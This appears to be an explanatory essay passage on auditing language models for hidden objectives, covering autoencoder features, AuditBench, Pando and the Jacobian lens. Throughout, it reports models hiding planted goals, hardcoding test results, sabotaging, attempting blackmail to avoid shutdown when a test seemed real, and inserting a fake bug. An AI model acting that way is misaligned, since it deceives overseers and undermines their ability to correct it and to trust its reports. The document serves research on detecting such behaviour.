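2A + B = (2, 0, 2) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 2)

A + C + 2D = (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) + (2, 0, 0) = (3, 1, 2)

Training favours the first, which needs fewer features. The auditor then looks up the texts in which A and B are strongest. If A is strongest in recipes and B in articles about training AI, she has learned something odd, since a recipe for banana bread should have nothing to do with training AI.

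In practice a great many features may be active, and most are uninteresting. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank them with a formula that favours rare ones:

score = (average strength in this text) × log(1 / share of all text in which the feature is active)

The auditors applied this scoring method to a model that had learned to give advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The method multiplies a feature's strength by a weight that is larger for rarer features. In an example with invented numbers, a feature for commas with a strength of 8 that is active half the time scores 8 × 0.69 = 5.5. A feature for women's clothing with a strength of 2 that is active once in a thousand words scores 2 × 6.9 = 13.8 and goes to the top of the auditor's list.

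In the Llama replication, one of the 20 strongest features was active when the model inserted a country's population, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. This is good evidence that the model had connected these habits. But before the extra training, the same feature had mostly accompanied chemistry and other technical writing, so its usual label would not have mentioned rewards. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and ran no auditing game, so they could not tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what to look for.

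### Replacing the human teams

AI agents can repeat an audit any number of times because each run starts without knowledge of the answer. Anthropic had agents play the original auditing game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its internal features. In one run, an agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. A single agent found the hidden objective 13 percent of the time. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

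Feature-reading and data search were the key tools, which supports the idea that auditors need to see inside the model. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had developed their agents on the same game, and because agents make some mistakes that people wouldn't.

Questioning looks better in later comparisons. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret, and had a smaller model guess the secret using different tools. Black-box methods worked best in every setting, especially starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". Sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

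*AuditBench* is a larger comparison that uses 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. An agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
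|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many computer-written openings for plain text, which the model continues | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many computer-written openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last method hurt the agent's performance because it produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a difference in some cases. In one version of the model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent discovered this scepticism once in 16 runs with chat alone, and 8 times after seeing features related to AI policy and criticism of government. When the agent could supply the openings of the model's answers, though, it succeeded 15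 times.

Sheshadri and colleagues also saw agents fail even when they had good evidence. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Much like the clinicians who saw a coloured spine on an X-ray, they had a true fact about the model but did not turn it into a suspicion worth testing.

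### When a model's explanations are false

If a model explains its own behaviour truthfully, an auditor may not need to look inside it. To separate this possibility from others, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each case had ten facts, one to four of which mattered. For example, a model might say yes to breaking a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models learned to give the true reason, some gave no reason, and some gave a false one that mentioned only irrelevant facts.

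An AI auditor saw ten cases with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool, then predicted the model's answers in other cases. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any inspection method. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how much each fact affects the answer improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

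Zhong and colleagues explain the first result with a limit on what inspection can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that a tool's output provides about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already has from earlier answers and explanations. If the tool provides nothing new, I is 0 and so is the gain, so a tool can't help an auditor who could have learned the same thing by asking the model. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

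For the second result, they distinguish what a model represents from what it uses in a decision. An autoencoder may show that "tool access enabled" is active simply because those words are in the case, whether or not they affect the answer. This limits the strong claim that assessment requires seeing inside the model, because an auditor can have the whole internal state and still see mostly things irrelevant to her question.

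### Faults that are too easy or too hard to find

Researchers planted the faults in all these models. This means that results can be checked against a known answer, but it may also make the tools look better or worse than they are. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. How easily the tools could detect the behaviour still varied greatly with the training method. It was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was usually much harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

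The *AuditBench* results also depend on how the models were trained. Having the model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in more than 80 percent of runs. On models that had learned from example conversations and then had the strictest training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The finding that questioning beat inspection therefore partly reflects the use of models trained on descriptions of themselves.

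*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with faults that arise on their own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says it is still an open challenge to get exceptional gains for AI auditors from these tools.

Real auditors also don't know whether there is anything to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But none of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless one.

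### Finding the aim and judging it

An auditor of the original model has to discover that its answers serve the reward model, which is an epistemic task, and judge that they ought to serve the user, which is a normative one. Chocolate in a recipe is a fault here only because the model adds it in response to a supposed quirk in the rating system and would add it even if the user had asked for plain banana bread.

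An auditor needs some idea of a good answer before she starts describing what a language model does. The model's answers contain countless regularities, such as frequent use of certain adjectives, and nobody can investigate them all, so she picks out the ones that look wrong. Someone who thought film tips were a nice touch might never have looked into them. Durán and Jongsma defended a different order for medicine, in which one first describes what the system does and then decides whether it's acceptable, but that order doesn't work well here.

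The hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* show how much judgement auditing involves. One group of models withholds information from users who might harm animals. An auditor can establish that as a fact, but a farmer and an animal rights campaigner may disagree about whether it is a defect. Another group always flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", which many people would call good manners. The researchers avoided such disagreements by scoring audits only on the behaviour they had planted. They acknowledge that the original Llama may have had problems of its own, and an agent that reported one of those would have found a real fault but received no credit for it.

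The *AuditBench* researchers and those who trained the hidden-objective model could decide what counted as a fault because they had created the fault themselves. Someone examining a commercial model would need a standard from elsewhere, such as the law, the developer's published promises or the interests of users, because even full access to the weights wouldn't supply one.

### Words that a model is ready to say

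Sparse autoencoders produce features that someone has to name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which produces words directly. It estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to use, now or later, even if the model never uses them.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state after the last layer determines the next word. For each layer, the researchers took a thousand texts and measured how a small change in the state at that layer would alter the final state, both at the same word and at later ones. They averaged the results into a table of numbers, J. The lens then works as follows:

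word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the state at the chosen layer. Multiplying it by J gives an estimate of its effect on the final state, and "norm" rescales the result. W is the model's table for converting a final state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An auditor reads the most probable words. Averaging over many texts separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it happens to produce in one text.

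Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words in the layers they studied. This happened with requests for recipes and even with "What is 17 times 23?", which is unrelated to the planted biases. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective.

A specialist who knows how developers use reward models could turn those two words into a hypothesis and test it in conversation. The words would mean little to a user with a maths question. She might take "bias" to mean prejudice rather than a flaw in a rating system, and the list also contained words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Anyone can already view such lists for some open models, but access alone doesn't make the models less opaque to people who can't interpret the lists. The specialists also had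 an advantage because they knew the objective and counted the two words that fitted it. An auditor without this knowledge would have had to pick them out of a much longer list.

The lens can also change how much people should trust a test. In one test, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the patterns for such words from the model's internal state, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still declined in the other 167, often on ethical grounds. Someone who had seen only the original result would have been too confident about how the model would behave outside a test. This is evidence against the claim that good testing makes it unnecessary to look inside a model, although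 a more realistic test might have shown the same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues don't think the lens is enough to monitor a model. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Some of its lists make no sense, and well-practised behaviour may not involve these patterns. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, a model that couldn't use them still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

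Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, respond enthusiastically in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call the ability to read unspoken content crucial for making models behave ethically. They also cite earlier research in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them, which is a reason not to rely on questioning alone, even when a model has no hidden objective. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

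### Schliesser on what opacity costs everyone else

Most people who depend on a language model will never have a team of auditors. Eric Schliesser, one of the philosophers who proposed "epistemology-cum-ethics", considers what this means for society in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). He calls opacity a design feature of current language models, since neither users nor engineers can follow the steps from input to output as they happen. He leaves open whether physics makes this unavoidable or whether somebody decided that transparency wasn't worth the tradeoff.

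Some of this opacity is clearly a choice. A company chooses whether to publish its training data, and a hospital chooses whether to replace a checklist with a language model. Schliesser expects many such replacements. As organisations redesign their work around these models, steps that people could once inspect will disappear, and the skills needed to deal with failures may disappear too.

He worries mainly that people will learn less from mistakes. After a plane crash, investigators study the flight recorder and may reassemble the wreckage. If they can't rule out a possible cause, they may guard against it anyway. If a language model leaves an allergy out of a summary of a patient's records and the patient is harmed, the hospital can see that the summary caused the harm. But it may never find out what caused the omission, so it won't know which other summaries to check.

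The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert. Schliesser agrees and says this is part of his argument. Governments have long dealt with the opacity of experts and officials through audits, courts and records, which cost money and create some opacity of their own. He sees no comparable institutions for language models yet, and thinks the companies that build the models have little incentive to consider the drawbacks.

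He also says that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. The Jacobian lens may be the beginning of one. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. But Anthropic had the transcript, the weights and the people to interpret them. To investigate its missing allergy this way, a hospital would need its supplier to keep the full input and the exact version of the model, and to let a specialist examine both.
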